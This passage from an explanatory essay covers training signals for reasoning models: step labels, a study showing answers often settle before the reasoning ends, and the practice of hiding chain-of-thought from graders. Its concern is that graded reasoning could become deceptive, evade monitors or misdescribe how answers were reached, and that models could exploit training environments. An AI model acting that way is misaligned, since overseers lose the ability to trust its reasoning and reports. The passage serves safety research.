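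It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn more as a brain does, says his conclusions may not carry over, and allows that for current systems there might be no drawback, or even a benefit. Disagreements among ProcessBench's experts showed that the auditing problem already exists on a small scale. The worry about aims is harder to test with step labels, because they record whether a line is acceptable, not why the policy wrote it.

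### When the answer is already settled

A line can be valid without having helped to produce the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when a model's answer stops changing. They asked for an answer before any reasoning, then cut each trace off after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. On the tile problem, a model that answers 50 before the first line and after every line has never changed its answer.

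They ran this test on 3,500 traces from Qwen3-4B. After they smoothed out brief changes that the model soon reversed, the results were:

| Task | Traces in which the answer changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 43.1% |
| Problems with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 56.6% |

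The paper's main finding is that the model changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But that 32% combines very different tasks, since the model almost never changed its first answer when choosing a tool and did so about three times in four on numeric problems. The last column seems to cover only traces where the answer changed, so its figure for tools would be based on about a dozen traces.

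Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by about 60 points on numeric problems and about 15 on multiple-choice questions. Datta and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping at that point saved around 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about 2 points or less. On numeric problems, however, saving about 860 tokens lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points.

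The title overstates the evidence. Suppose a model gets 50 and then checks that 50/200 equals 16/64. The check doesn't change the answer, so it counts under this method as coming after the decision, but it would have mattered if the answer had been wrong. With four options, a blind guess at the start will also match the final answer a quarter of the time. The experiments used fairly small models, up to 30 billion parameters, and the numeric problems all had single-token answers.

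Even so, the results suggest a problem with step labels. About half of the reasoning on numeric problems came after the last change, and a PRM would score those lines like any others. Rewarding them might improve the explanation without improving how the model finds answers, and an annotator can't tell from the text which lines affected the answer.

Some training on reasoning improves more than the wording of the traces. In the miracle-steps study, training on rubrics also helped the model find more right answers, which better presentation alone wouldn't do. This doesn't show that the traces became more faithful, because a model can get better at solving problems and still describe its methods inaccurately.

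### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that training a model based on how its reasoning reads can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. This matters because developers now check written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable if a person or another model can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

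The usual precaution is to have a program remove the policy's reasoning before passing the response to the grader. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, but its verdict isn't part of the reward.

OpenAI used this precaution in deliberative alignment, a method it published in December 2024 for teaching models to follow safety policies written by people. In the first stage of training, a model with the relevant policy in its prompt produced reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by a response. OpenAI filtered these examples and used them for SFT, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model had to learn it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a judge model scored the responses with access to the policy but not to the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

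Deliberative alignment therefore trains on reasoning in the first stage and leaves it ungraded in the second. The first stage does shape how the reasoning reads, but the policy is copying a fixed set of examples, so it can't learn by trial and error which wordings a grader approves of.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that models need to write out some of their thinking on hard tasks, which gives monitors a chance to catch bad intentions. They warned that new training methods or architectures could easily remove that chance. They asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and deploy a model, but did not call for a ban on supervising reasoning.

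Datta and colleagues' results fit the first part of this argument. A model that needs written reasoning to solve a numeric problem has to put something useful in the trace. But if its choice of tool is already determined before it starts writing, the trace could contain almost anything. A monitor should therefore be more reliable on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

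By September 2026, OpenAI had included the precaution in a wider set of proposed rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also proposed that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The graders should also penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. OpenAI describes these as early guidelines that it expects to change.

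OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Evaluating it during training is useful because hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. In GRPO, a good score for the response still makes every token of the reasoning before it more likely. The same parameters also produce both the reasoning and the response, so training the response to sound a certain way may change the reasoning too.

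A developer who follows the rule strictly can't apply the miracle-steps rubrics to hidden reasoning, and so gives up their gains in accuracy. No published experiment seems to measure how rewarding reasoning affects both accuracy and monitorability in the same model, so it is hard to say how much monitorability a developer would lose for a given improvement in reasoning.

### What the rule means for each signal

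Some signals can do without the reasoning and others can't:

| Signal | Can it use the final response alone? | When must it read the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | Yes | Not needed |
| Preference pair | Yes, if annotators compare responses | When the choice depends on hidden steps |
| Step label | Only if the response shows its steps | Always, for hidden steps |
| Rubric | Yes, if the criteria concern the response | For criteria about hidden steps, such as a valid reduction |

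This rule limits the use of step labels the most. Developers can still use a PRM to monitor hidden reasoning or to choose among finished traces, as long as they don't then train the policy on the chosen traces. Filtering training data by step scores, as PROF does, applies a milder form of the same pressure, because the policy learns from the traces that scored well.

Preference pairs need some care. An annotator may compare only the responses, but if each text in the pair includes the reasoning, the DPO loss covers the reasoning too. A developer can avoid this by treating the reasoning as part of the prompt. If z is the reasoning and u the response, the margin becomes

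m = β log [π(u_w | x, z_w) / π_ref(u_w | x, z_w)] − β log [π(u_l | x, z_l) / π_ref(u_l | x, z_l)].

The loss now contains no reasoning tokens. But the log Z terms cancel only when both texts have the same prompt, and here the prompts include different reasoning, so the result is only an approximation. The loss also doesn't directly train the model's reasoning, only the response that follows it.

SFT on human traces involves no grader, so a rule about graders doesn't cover it, but it still changes how a model's reasoning reads. If a model copies expressions of doubt from think-aloud transcripts, a monitor could mistake them for real doubts. Anyone training on such transcripts should probably test monitorability before and after.

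### Explanations written for the user

Many of these objections are weaker when the steps are part of the response. A user who asks how many tiles are blue may want to see the working, in which case the model should get that right too. Annotators can label the steps shown, and a rubric can require a valid reduction, while the hidden reasoning stays available to monitors.

Suppose the model simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s in its hidden reasoning, then tells the user to divide both numbers by 16. The explanation is sound, and the user can check it, but it isn't how the model got the answer. It resembles an expert's polished solution in this way, and step labels are well suited to judging that kind of writing.

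The labels can't make the explanation a true account of the model's reasoning, so developers shouldn't present it as one. The labels also work less well for claims the reader can't check. Anyone can verify that 16 goes into 64, but "I compared twelve studies and they all agree" might earn approval whether or not it is true. Byrnes expects grading explanations to gradually make them more manipulative, and even false where auditors can't check them. For claims about what the model did, it would be better to give annotators a record of its searches and other actions.

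A developer could instead have a second model summarise the hidden reasoning for users, as OpenAI suggests. Training the summariser to write clearly does not train the policy that did the reasoning. People could compare the summaries with the original traces and mark errors and omissions, as long as the developer uses those marks to train only the summariser.
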